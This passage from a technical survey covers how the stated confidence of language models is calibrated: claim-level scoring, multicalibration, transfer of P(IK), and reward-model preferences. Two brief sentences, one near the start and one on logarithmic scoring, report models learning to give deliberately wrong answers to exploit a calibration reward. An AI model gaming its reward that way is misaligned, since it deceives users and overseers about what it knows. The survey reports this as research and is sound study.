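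RLCR is the natural starting point because it requires little more than ordinary correctness-reward training and is supported by a proof. CalibSFT seems the most useful addition when a model rarely states low confidence. When answers can't be checked, self-feedback is the only option in the table, but its effect on calibration is the least certain.

Most of the tests used open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much these methods would help the largest models. Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding calibration alone is riskier with larger models, which may learn to exploit the reward by giving wrong answers on purpose.

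Wu and colleagues compared their 4-billion-parameter model with much larger ones, which they only asked to state a confidence, without training them. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the small model trained on even thresholds had an AUROC of 0.902 and GPT-5 had 0.706. Their smooth ECEs were similar, at 0.177 and 0.160, and GPT-5 got 68.0% of the problems right, compared with 39.5% for the small model. Wu and colleagues consider AUROC a fair basis for comparing weak and strong models, but it depends on the mix of questions that each model finds easy or hard. The small model's lead therefore shows that it separates its own right and wrong answers well on this test, but is weaker evidence that it knows its limits better than GPT-5 does.

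## Calibration of long and open-ended answers

RLCR and related methods need answers that a program can mark right or wrong, but much of what people ask language models to write can't be marked that way. A biography, for example, might contain 20 statements, of which 15 are true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that every calibration measure needs a confidence and a judgment of correctness for each answer, and that researchers have not agreed on how to define either for open-ended text.

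### What the confidence refers to

A confidence of 0.8 in a long answer can mean several things:

- Whole-answer confidence: the probability that everything in the answer is true. It is calibrated if 80% of the answers given 0.8 contain no errors.
- Claim-level confidence: a separate probability for each claim. It is calibrated if 80% of the claims given 0.8 are true.
- Graded confidence: a prediction of a quality score between 0 and 1, such as the share of claims that are true. It is calibrated if the answers given 0.8 have an average score of 0.8.

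These can differ widely for the same text. Suppose a model writes answers with ten claims each, and 90% of its claims are true. The chance that a whole answer is free of errors depends on how the errors are distributed:

| Distribution of errors | Claims that are true | Answers with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 90% | 35% |
| All ten claims are true or false together | 90% | 90% |
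| Exactly one false claim in every answer | 90% | 0% |

If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With 20 claims, it is about 12%. If the model writes "I'm 90% sure of this" under each answer, 90% accurately predicts the share of claims that are true. But a reader who takes it as the chance that the answer contains no mistakes will be misled by both answers.

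Graded confidence can also hide differences in how scores are spread across answers. A model could average 0.7 because each answer is 70% true, or because 70% of its answers are entirely true and the rest are entirely false. If only answers that score at least 0.8 count as correct, none do in the first case and 70% do in the second.

### Measuring claims one by one

Most claim-level studies follow FActScore (Min et al., 2023), a method for checking biographies. A language model splits the text into short claims, the researchers obtain a confidence for each claim, and a model checks each claim against a source such as Wikipedia. The researchers then group the claims by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE). Each step can introduce errors.

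The way an answer is split into claims affects its measured accuracy. "Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, was born in 1815" can count as one claim or three. If a model always gets the nationality and profession right in such sentences but gets the year right half the time, it is right on 50% of the sentences but 83% of the claims. Splitting can also change what a stated confidence means. If a model is 75% confident that an engineer worked for both Ferrari and McLaren, it should be at least that confident about each team, but the splitter may attach the same 75% to each claim.

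If the text doesn't state a confidence for a claim, one way to estimate it is to sample more answers and count how many support the claim. Suppose that of ten more answers, four support the claim, one contradicts it and five don't mention it. The confidence is 0.4 if researchers count all ten answers and 0.8 if they leave out the five that don't mention the claim.

The checking step may count a true claim as false because the source doesn't mention it. If this happens to 5% of true claims, a group of claims that is 90% true will appear to be 85.5% true, and a calibrated model will look overconfident. The checking model also makes other mistakes.

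Claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, which adds to the usual problems with binning. If there are 100 answers with 20 claims each, and the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.2, a standard formula from survey statistics shows that the 2,000 claims carry only about as much information as 2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 417 independent ones. When researchers bootstrap, they should resample whole answers instead of individual claims, or the confidence interval will be too narrow.

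### Claims compared with whole answers

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) applied this procedure to seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The questions asked for biographies, for facts on 38 topics, and for descriptions of things that users had mentioned to chatbots. GPT-4o split the answers and checked the claims against Wikipedia and Google Search results. The study calculated ECE for individual claims and for whole answers, using the average confidence and the share of true claims in each answer. In the terms used here, the figures for whole answers measure graded confidence. The results for Mistral 7B on biographies were:

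| Source of the confidence | ECE, claims | ECE, answers | AUROC, claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), with the surrounding text or prompt | 24.8% | 8.3% | 0.775 |
| P(True), claim alone | 30.2% | 16.0% | 0.752 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 44.5% | 41.4% | 0.650 |
| Share of other answers that support the claim | 13.7% | 8.5% | 0.819 |
| The same, ignoring answers that don't mention it | 42.2% | 38.7% | 0.650 |

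Lowering confidence in a claim when the model's other answers omit it worked much better than ignoring the omissions. This is probably because a model that invents a detail in one answer often leaves it out of the others instead of contradicting it.

The study concludes that models can look well calibrated on whole answers but be poorly calibrated on individual claims. In its published tables, ECE was higher for claims than for whole answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. But averaging would often produce this result by itself, because overconfidence in some claims cancels underconfidence in others. Suppose every answer has five claims at 0.9 confidence and five at 0.5, and 70% of each group are true. The ECE for claims is 0.20, but the average confidence in an answer is 0.70, which matches the share of true claims. When a model is overconfident about nearly every claim, few errors cancel, which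 probably explains why the ratings did about equally badly on both measures.

The Brier score falls even more when it is calculated for whole answers. If ten independent claims each have a 70% chance of being true and the model assigns each one 70% confidence, the expected Brier score for individual claims is 0.21. For the share of claims that are true, it is 0.021, because that share varies much less than a single outcome. A lower Brier score for whole answers is therefore not evidence that the model's confidence is more accurate.

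Larger models gave better ratings. On biographies, the ECE for claims fell from 41.5% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 to 11.4% with the 72-billion-parameter version. AUROC rose only from 0.642 to 0.716, so some of the drop in ECE may reflect more accurate biographies. The ECE of confidence based on agreement between answers hardly changed with size, at 10.9% for the smaller model and 11.2% for the larger.

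Combining the agreement and rating signals helped Llama 3 8B. On biographies, a weighted average of the two had an ECE of 10.9%. A version that also accounts for disagreement, in effect by subtracting a small multiple of the squared difference between the signals, had an ECE of 4.1%. This adjustment can only lower confidence, which suits an overconfident model. It brought no improvement on the questions about 38 topics, where the weighted average already had an ECE of 3.3%.

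### Judging a text by its reader's forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a reader's forecasts rather than the text itself. It defines a model as calibrated for a particular reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated after reading what the model wrote. For example, a doctor might read a model's notes on her patients and estimate the probability of each possible diagnosis. If the diagnoses she considers 60% likely are correct 60% of the time, and her other estimates are equally accurate, the notes are calibrated for her. The same notes might not be calibrated for a reader who interprets "fairly sure" differently.

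This definition turns the problem back into one of short answers, since the reader's forecast concerns a question that has an answer. Band and colleagues used it to train the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2:

1. They took questions from TriviaQA and had another model turn each one into a request for a paragraph on the topic.
2. The base model wrote several paragraphs for each request. Another model combined them into one summary that stated how sure the model was, based on how often each claim appeared.
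3. They trained the base model to write these summaries itself.
4. They continued with reinforcement learning. A simulated reader, made of two smaller trained models, listed the possible answers in a paragraph and gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, with a penalty if the probabilities didn't add up to 1.

The correct answer to one test question was that Hiram Percy Maxim invented the silencer. The trained model's paragraph assigned 50% to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. A reader who adopted these probabilities would earn a reward of ln 0.25 = −1.39. A comparison model trained only for accuracy stated that he invented the machine gun, which gives the reader no reason to consider the silencer. A reader who therefore gave the silencer zero probability would earn a reward of minus infinity.

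The logarithmic score encouraged deliberately wrong answers in the experiments by Tan and colleagues, but it doesn't here, because a paragraph that leaves out the true answer scores badly no matter how little confidence it expresses.

The researchers tested the models on trivia, on biomedical questions and on biographies, which had not been part of the training. For the biographies, they scored individual claims with a method like FActScore:

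| Version | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: ECE | Biomedical: accuracy | Biomedical: ECE | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 63.3% | 0.37 | 38.0% | 0.62 | 39.9% | 0.60 |
| Summaries only | 61.0% | 0.17 | 38.5% | 0.39 | 44.5% | 0.30 |
| Summaries and reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 0.11 | 38.9% | 0.34 | 46.8% | 0.27 |

The accuracy-trained model's ECE equals its share of wrong answers in every test, so readers were taking everything it wrote as certain, which made it easy to beat on calibration. The ECEs were similar on trivia with human readers, who were told to ignore what they already knew, at 0.40 for the accuracy-trained model and 0.12 after the full training. The ECE on biomedical questions is still large, at 0.34, so the training only partly carries over to other subjects.

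Prompting was less effective than training unless the prompt contained examples. Asking GPT-4 to state probabilities in its paragraphs hardly changed its ECE on trivia (0.21 compared with 0.22). With eight example summaries in the prompt, its ECE was 0.12.

### A score after every sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, train a model to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A checker gives each sentence a factuality score on the same scale, since a sentence can be partly true. With both scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, the reward for a sentence with factuality f and confidence c rises with

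f × ln(c) + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c),

which is highest when c equals f. If a sentence is 70% true, the best confidence is therefore 0.7, so this is graded calibration applied to sentences.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B in two ways. In GRPO, the model writes the text and its scores, and a copy of the model checks the facts. In DPO, the model learns to prefer a text with the checker's scores to the same text with random wrong scores. The formula alone has the loophole that Tan and colleagues describe. DPO avoids it because both versions contain the same sentences. For GRPO, Zhang and colleagues added rewards for informative text and correct format. They report that neither the length nor the factual accuracy of the answers decreased.

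Models that write different texts are hard to compare, so one test had every method score the same fixed answers, sentence by sentence. For Llama 3 8B, the ECE for graded labels and the rank correlation between confidence and factuality were:

| Method | Training domain: ECE | Training domain: correlation | Biographies: ECE | Biographies: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked directly | 6.0% | 0.09 | 24.1% | 0.01 |
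| LUQ, based on agreement between samples | 21.5% | 0.57 | 29.5% | 0.64 |
| Supervised tuning only | 15.2% | 0.51 | 25.8% | 0.56 |
| GRPO | 2.5% | 0.57 | 4.2% | 0.65 |
| DPO | 5.0% | 0.60 | 7.3% | 0.66 |

The untrained model had a low ECE of 6.0%, but its confidence was almost unrelated to which sentences were true, with a correlation of 0.09. GRPO had a far lower ECE than LUQ but almost the same correlation, so its main advantage is that its confidence scores are on the right scale. Simple recalibration might give LUQ much of the same benefit. GRPO still takes less compute to use, because LUQ has to sample several answers and compare them. On 792 questions, the trained Gemma model was 20 times faster than LUQ. Combining LUQ with the DPO model's scores raised the correlation by about 0.05, so each contains information that the other lacks.

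Reinforcement learning also seems to have taught the model to treat the scores as a scale. For one false sentence, the GRPO model's most likely score was 2, followed by 3, 4 and 5. For the model trained only with supervised tuning, the most likely score was 0, followed by 10.

### Code and tasks with many steps

Correctness can be easier to define for code than for essays. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that programmers already use unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the expected results. If a program counts as correct when it passes all its tests, the usual calibration measures apply to the model's confidence in the program as a whole. But if the tests miss bugs, the model's confidence will look more accurate than it is.

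Confidence in parts of a program is harder to define because a line of code isn't true or false by itself, and one bad line can make the whole program fail. Zhang and colleagues say their method could be extended to code and other kinds of text, but they did not test this.

Mathematical solutions have the same difficulty, because each step relies on earlier ones. When Wu and colleagues extended their training to individual steps, they found that removing a doubtful step often left a solution that made no sense, so they proposed highlighting the step for the user instead. They scored only the steps of the final written solution, because correctness is ambiguous while the model is still reasoning. For example, a step that spots an earlier mistake is right but may mean that the solution is less likely to succeed. They had no labels for individual steps, so the model had to learn from whether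 the final answer was right.

They measured the benefit by comparing the ratio of right to wrong content with and without the flags or refusals, averaged over all confidence thresholds. On very hard mathematics problems, refusing whole answers gave a gain of 0.806 on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio was 2.2 times as high. Flagging individual steps gave a gain of 0.183, or 1.2 times as high on the same assumption, compared with a gain of 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

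An agent can fail at most of its long tasks even if its confidence in each step is calibrated. If a task has 20 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, the agent completes the whole task 36% of the time. An agent that asks the user for help only when its confidence in a step falls below 90% would never ask during such a task. If the agent notices and repairs half its mistakes, the success rate rises to 60%. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing how often the agent recovers from mistakes, as well as its confidence in each step.

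Confidence in a step may also assume that the earlier steps were right. Suppose one model makes a plan that has a 60% chance of being right, and another is 95% sure that it carried out the plan correctly. The chance that both steps went well is 57%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that overconfident errors spread this way through systems that chain models together, and that standard measures miss dangerous actions that a model takes only rarely. They argue from earlier work and report no new experiments.

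### Dependent claims, vague claims and several good answers

Dependence between claims also complicates measuring calibration in ordinary prose. Suppose a biography states that a chemist studied in Vienna and then names her supervisor there. If there is a 60% chance that she studied in Vienna, and a 90% chance that the supervisor's name is right if she did, the second claim has only a 54% chance of being true. A model that gives the supervisor 0.9, meaning "assuming she studied in Vienna", is correct but will look overconfident by 36 points if the claim is scored on its own. Researchers have to specify whether the confidence in a claim assumes that the earlier claims are true.

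Vague claims can make a model look better than it is. Suppose one model writes ten precise claims about a person, such as dates and employers, and half are true. Another model writes five precise claims, also true half the time, and five vague ones like "she was influential in her field", which are true 98% of the time. The second model's accuracy is 74%, and it can be perfectly calibrated, but the reader learns half as many precise facts. Band and colleagues found that training on summaries raised the accuracy of biographies from 39.9% to 44.5%, and they suspect the gain came from a larger share of claims that were less precise but still correct.

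Measuring confidence by agreement between samples also favours such claims. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, confidence measured this way was lowest in the middle of answers, probably because models tend to begin and end with general statements, which recur from sample to sample, while the specific facts in between vary.

Scoring a text by the forecasts a reader makes from it partly solves the problem of vagueness. A paragraph that says only that Maxim made an important invention doesn't help the reader choose between a silencer and a machine gun, so it scores badly on that question. But the test covers only the questions researchers ask. Using fixed texts, as in the sentence-by-sentence comparison above, also stops a model from gaining by being vague, but it doesn't show how vague the model's own writing would be.

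When a question has several good answers, disagreement between samples doesn't mean that the model is unsure. If a user asks for a good novel for a ten-year-old, 20 samples might name ten suitable books, twice each. The sampled confidence in each book is then only 0.1, although all ten are good answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish this kind of uncertainty, which comes from the question, from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. More training or a search for documents can reduce only the second kind.

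The reader's forecasts don't solve this problem, because they assume only one answer can be correct. If four novels are equally good and the answer key lists one of them at random, the best forecast gives each a 25% probability. A reader could easily conclude that each recommendation is probably bad. It makes more sense to estimate the probability that each book is suitable, and these probabilities can add up to more than 100%. But someone still has to decide what counts as suitable, and that can't be looked up in a source like Wikipedia.

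## Calibration by topic, difficulty and group, and in unfamiliar domains

Suppose a model gives 0.8 confidence to 100 answers about the capitals of US states and to 100 answers about which paper first proved a theorem. It gets 95 of the capitals right but only 65 of the papers. Overall, 80% of its answers are right, so its ECE is zero. But a mathematician who asks only about papers will find that 35% of the answers are wrong, instead of the 20% implied by the model's confidence. A model can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be overconfident on one topic, because calibration averages over all the questions. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with state capitals and academic citations.

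Conditional calibration requires the match between confidence and accuracy to hold within each group of questions:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p, question in group g) = p, for every p and every group g.

The groups can be topics, difficulty levels, languages or anything else that sorts questions. Multicalibration is conditional calibration for several groups at once, which can overlap. For example, a question can belong to both "mathematics" and "needs high-school knowledge", and confidence has to be calibrated within each group.

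*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim et al., 2017) introduced multicalibration to make predictions about people fairer. A lender's predictions are calibrated for a poor community if they give every member the community's average chance of repaying a loan, but the lender will then turn down members who would almost certainly repay. Multicalibration requires accurate probabilities for those members too, if the lender's data can identify them.

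Average confidence can equal accuracy in every group even when the individual forecasts are wrong. If everyone in a group has a 50% chance of repaying a loan, a forecaster who says 100% for half of them and 0% for the other half gets the average right, even though each forecast is off by 50 percentage points.

### Patching the confidences

With separate topics, a developer can fit a recalibration map for each one. When groups overlap, correcting one group can spoil another, so the algorithm makes small corrections, called patches, until all the groups are close enough:

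1. Round every confidence to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1.
2. For each group and each confidence level, compare the confidence with the share of labelled answers that are correct.
3. Find the combination of group and level with the largest error, which is its share of all answers times its squared gap, and move the confidence of those answers by the gap.
4. Repeat until every remaining error is within a chosen tolerance.

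Suppose a model gives 0.8 to 400 answers, and the two groups are mathematics questions and hard questions:

| 100 answers each | Share correct | Start | Patch 1: hard | Patch 2: mathematics | Patch 3: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | 50% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Other hard questions | 70% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Easy mathematics | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Other easy questions | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

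Hard questions are patched first because only 120 of those 200 answers are right. After the first patch, confidence is too high on the hard mathematics answers and too low on the other hard answers. The next two patches correct both errors.

Each patch lowers the Brier score by the error it removes, here 0.02, 0.0025 and 0.0025, so the score falls from 0.220 to 0.195. The algorithm must eventually stop, because every patch lowers the score by at least a minimum amount and the score can't fall below zero. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, unlike many other fairness requirements.

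### Patching the confidence of language models

Questions to a language model don't come already grouped, so Detommaso and colleagues created groups either by clustering questions with similar meanings or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics. They then patched the P(True) of four open models on six question sets.

The basic algorithm overfitted, because some combinations of group and level contain few answers. Their improved version patches all of a group's answers above or below a given level, which gives it more data for each correction. It also stops when the Brier score on separate answers no longer improves. The table shows the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within topics of MMLU, using the yes-or-no annotations as groups. It also includes a single map of the Platt type, fitted to all questions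 without any groups:

| Topic | Uncorrected | Single map | Basic patching | Improved patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Ethics | 0.178 | 0.021 | 0.075 | 0.019 |
| Security | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Religion | 0.089 | 0.068 | 0.081 | 0.064 |
| Average of all 16 topics | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.023 |

The improved patching beat the single map on all 16 topics, but only slightly. The single map achieved about 94% of the improvement without using topic information, probably because P(True) was wrong in similar ways across most topics. Patching should help more when P(True) is too high on some topics and too low on others, as in the example of capitals and papers.

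### Why not every group?

No method can calibrate a model on every possible group of questions. For example, the questions a model answers wrongly form a group, and calibration on that group would require zero confidence in every wrong answer, so the model would have to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with rain forecasts for ten days in two cities. The forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain each day and city B a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. A's sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than B's, and the mayor of A could complain about this, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

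They therefore limit the groups to those that a reasonably simple rule can identify beforehand and that contain at least a minimum share of all cases. Their proof requires a number of labelled cases that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles it. Halving the minimum share nearly triples the number required, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45.

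Small groups are therefore the main obstacle. Twenty yes-or-no annotations allow more than a million combinations, so 1,000 labelled answers would leave nearly all of them empty. Even a group with 50 answers at one confidence level gives only a rough estimate of the share correct.

### Hard and easy questions

Difficulty is one of the groupings that matters most in practice. Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, meaning that they committed to a plan of analysis before seeing the results. They tested five reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4) and six chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). Some of the results on law school logic puzzles and college admission reading questions were:

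| Model | Logic: accuracy | Logic: confidence | Reading: accuracy | Reading: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 64% | 95% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% | 99% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 100% | 94% | 87% |
| o3 | 97% | 82% | 98% | 76% |

The logic puzzles were hard for GPT-4o but easy for o3, which was underconfident on them by 15 points. Overconfidence therefore seems to depend on how hard a test is for a particular model, although DeepSeek-R1 was slightly overconfident on puzzles that were easy for it. Only 86 logic puzzles remained after the researchers removed any that at least one model had not answered in a usable form. With that many puzzles, GPT-4o's accuracy has a standard deviation of about five points, which is far too small to explain a gap of 50 points.

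The comparison between tests was not part of the registered plan. Psychology also has an older explanation for the hard-easy pattern, which doesn't require any tendency to overrate oneself. According to Michael and colleagues, Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

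Even a perfectly calibrated model can look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Suppose half the questions are hard and half are easy, and the model gets 50% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones right. It recognises each kind correctly 75% of the time. When a question seems easy, the model's chance of being right is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80, and when a question seems hard, its chance is 0.60. If it states these numbers as its confidence, it is calibrated, but its average confidence is 65% on the hard questions, 15 points too high, and 75% on the easy ones, 15 points too low.

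Grouping topics by the model's own results can make it look overconfident on hard topics and underconfident on easy ones by chance alone. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly and always states 70% confidence. If each topic has ten questions, and topics count as hard when the model got six or fewer right and easy when it got eight or more right, its accuracy will average about 54% on the hard topics and 85% on the easy ones. The model will appear overconfident by 16 points on the hard topics and underconfident by 15 on the easy ones, but both gaps would disappear on new questions from the same topics.

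Studies that use the same answers to define difficulty and to measure accuracy are the most prone to this problem. Comparing whole tests reduces the effect of chance, but a test can still be hard for reasons the model can't recognise from the questions. Very easy tests also leave almost no room for overconfidence, so almost any error in a model's confidence will look like underconfidence.

LifeEval, the set of questions about age at death, avoids most of these problems because the researchers set the difficulty in advance through details in the question. If a model overstates its chance of guessing within one year, hidden difficulty can't be the reason.

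Michael and colleagues measured the slope of overconfidence against question difficulty on LifeEval. A slope of 0 means confidence fully adjusts to difficulty, and a slope of 1 means it doesn't change with difficulty. The average slope was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed between easy and hard questions.

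Part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory, because the life tables behind LifeEval are public. A language model checking the responses found strong signs of specific table values in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses and 72% of DeepSeek-R1's. But it found them in at most 0.3% of the responses from the two Claude Sonnet models, whose slopes were still only 0.18 and 0.33. The hard-easy pattern also remained when the researchers kept only responses without any such signs.

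### Training a model to predict what it knows

Confidence can also be poorly calibrated on kinds of questions that developers didn't use to train or fit it. This distribution shift can be in subject, format, language or time. For example, the guarantee for Detommaso and colleagues' patched confidences covers only prompts like those used for patching. Huang and colleagues' multilingual tuning experiments involved a shift in language.

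P(IK), the estimated probability that the model knows the answer, gives a clear test of how far trained confidence transfers. Kadavath and colleagues trained it as follows:

1. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1.
2. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data.
3. They added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model with log loss to predict the label from the question alone.

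With these labels, the loss on the question is lowest when P(IK) is 20/30, or 0.67. This is a probability of answering correctly, which isn't always the same as knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three quarters of the time if it picked at random.

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues then tested the 52-billion-parameter model on other tasks, and compared it with a version trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python code together. Neither version trained on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K:

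| Test | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier score | Four tasks: AUROC | Four tasks: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a story passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python code | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained version separated the arithmetic questions it could answer from the others very well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. On story passages, it gave low P(IK) to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%. It was mostly underconfident on new tasks. Training on four tasks improved calibration on school mathematics but changed the underconfidence to overconfidence, so even the direction of the error is hard to predict.

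Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is in general. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models pretrained on different data, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other model got right, for example 46% compared with 41%. P(IK) therefore partly reflects what the particular model knows, but the difference on these questions was small.

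### Learning from graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models to judge an answer after seeing it. They collected about 20,000 graded answers from 16 public question sets and compared three ways of learning from them, using base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B:

- Probe: a small network reads the features of the unchanged model.
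- LoRA: the small network reads the features, and a small set of added weights can change them.
- LoRA with a prompt: the model learns to choose between "no" and "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct.

The last method worked best. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat methods without training, and the gains from more data shrank after about 5,000. Training also needed a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions. The penalty lowered the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% and hardly changed AUROC.

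Kapoor and colleagues tested several kinds of shift. The training data contained almost no social science, but the trained confidence worked about as well on social science as on other MMLU subjects. Transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions was harder than the reverse. The probe transferred poorly to open-ended questions, but LoRA with a prompt transferred well and even beat a probe trained on them. LoRA with a prompt also gave lower confidence than the untrained method on questions with no known answer.

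A model can do fairly well at this task without judging the answers. Kapoor and colleagues compare such a model to someone who speaks only English but records how often a friend makes mistakes in each foreign language. That person can estimate the chance of a mistake by recognising the language. To test for this shortcut, they replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so that only the questions could help predict the grades. The resulting model did about as well as the probe but much worse than the model trained on the real answers.

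Mistral 7B was better than Llama 2 7B at predicting whether Llama 2 7B's answers were right. The P(IK) experiments found a small advantage for self-knowledge, but P(IK) is predicted from the question alone. Once there is an answer, a more capable model can check it, whoever wrote it. One strong model could therefore estimate confidence for others, given a small set of graded answers.

### Which signals transfer best

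When the subject changes, a model's ranking of answers by confidence often holds up better than its probabilities do. P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions well but gave them the wrong probabilities. The model that Damani and colleagues trained with RLCR likewise kept its AUROC on other question sets, although its ECE rose sharply. In such cases, a few hundred graded answers from the new subject may be enough to recalibrate the probabilities. They would not help much with the story passages, where the ranking was weak.

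Among trained confidence signals, the evidence of transfer is best for those that score a finished answer and whose training can change the model's features. A probe on frozen features takes less compute but is less reliable across formats. A score based on the question alone can easily reflect which topics are hard instead of what makes an answer wrong.

Confidence signals that need no training avoid the problem of fitting to one subject, but they have other weaknesses. On open-ended MMLU questions, Kapoor and colleagues found that agreement among ten sampled answers could be well calibrated but separated right from wrong answers poorly. Stated confidence separated them better but was poorly calibrated, even after temperature scaling.

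Confidence in long reasoning in specialised fields is difficult to estimate, even with trained estimators. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, collected 347,496 graded reasoning texts from six models on clinical, financial, legal, mathematical and general questions. They compared more than ten methods that estimate confidence from the models' internal representations. The best AUROC was 0.672 and the best ECE was 0.148, from different kinds of method. More complex designs did not reliably beat simpler ones.

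### Forecasts of future events

A question about the future, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates next March, goes beyond the period the training data covers. The data doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to estimate a probability instead of recalling a fact. A fair test needs events whose outcomes became known only after the training data ended. Otherwise the model may recall the outcomes, and good calibration on past elections would be weak evidence that it will be well calibrated on the next one.

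The frequency of outcomes can also change. If 35% of last year's questions had the answer "yes", a model that gave every question a 35% chance of "yes" would have been calibrated. If the share rises to 50% this year, the same forecasts are 15 percentage points too low, and so are those from any recalibration map fitted to the old frequency.

Forecasting tests also contain less information than their size suggests, because one surprise can decide many questions. A single unexpected election result could make a model look badly overconfident. If a test has ten questions on each of ten events, and outcomes within an event have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 questions carry about as much information as 18 independent ones.

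LifeEval is a forecasting test without this difficulty, because life tables give the probability of each outcome. Some models did very well. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated 53.4% confidence on average, while its real chance of being right was 53.8%, and its ECE was 0.025. But such tables exist because millions of people have already died at recorded ages. For an election or a war, a model has only a few loosely similar cases to estimate the chance from.

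## Calibration of language models used as judges and reward models

An election settles whether a forecast about it was right. Nothing similar settles which of two draft emails is better, so developers ask people to compare them or, to save time and money, ask a language model. Models do this work in three roles:

- Judge: reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one.
- Grader: reads one response and marks it, for example as correct or incorrect.
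- Reward model: gives each response a score, which developers use to train another model.

A judge is calibrated if people agree with it 80% of the time when it gives a response an 80% chance of being the better one. A grader is calibrated if, among responses it gives an 80% chance of being good, 80% are good according to an answer key or a human marker. A reward model's scores aren't probabilities, so researchers convert them into predicted preferences and compare those with people's choices.

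A model can choose between responses better by comparing them directly than by scoring each one separately. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses separately from 0 to 100 and also compare them in pairs. The separate scores tied in 60% of 7,000 pairs because GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, while direct comparisons tied in 4%. Choosing by direct comparison achieved 61% of the possible gain over a random choice, compared with 21% for the separate scores.

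### From rewards to preferences

The usual conversion is a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing.

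Multiplying the rewards changes the predictions. Doubling them keeps every ranking the same but turns a predicted 73% preference into 88%. In preference training, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. An overconfident reward model therefore pushes the trained model further from its starting point than people's preferences justify.

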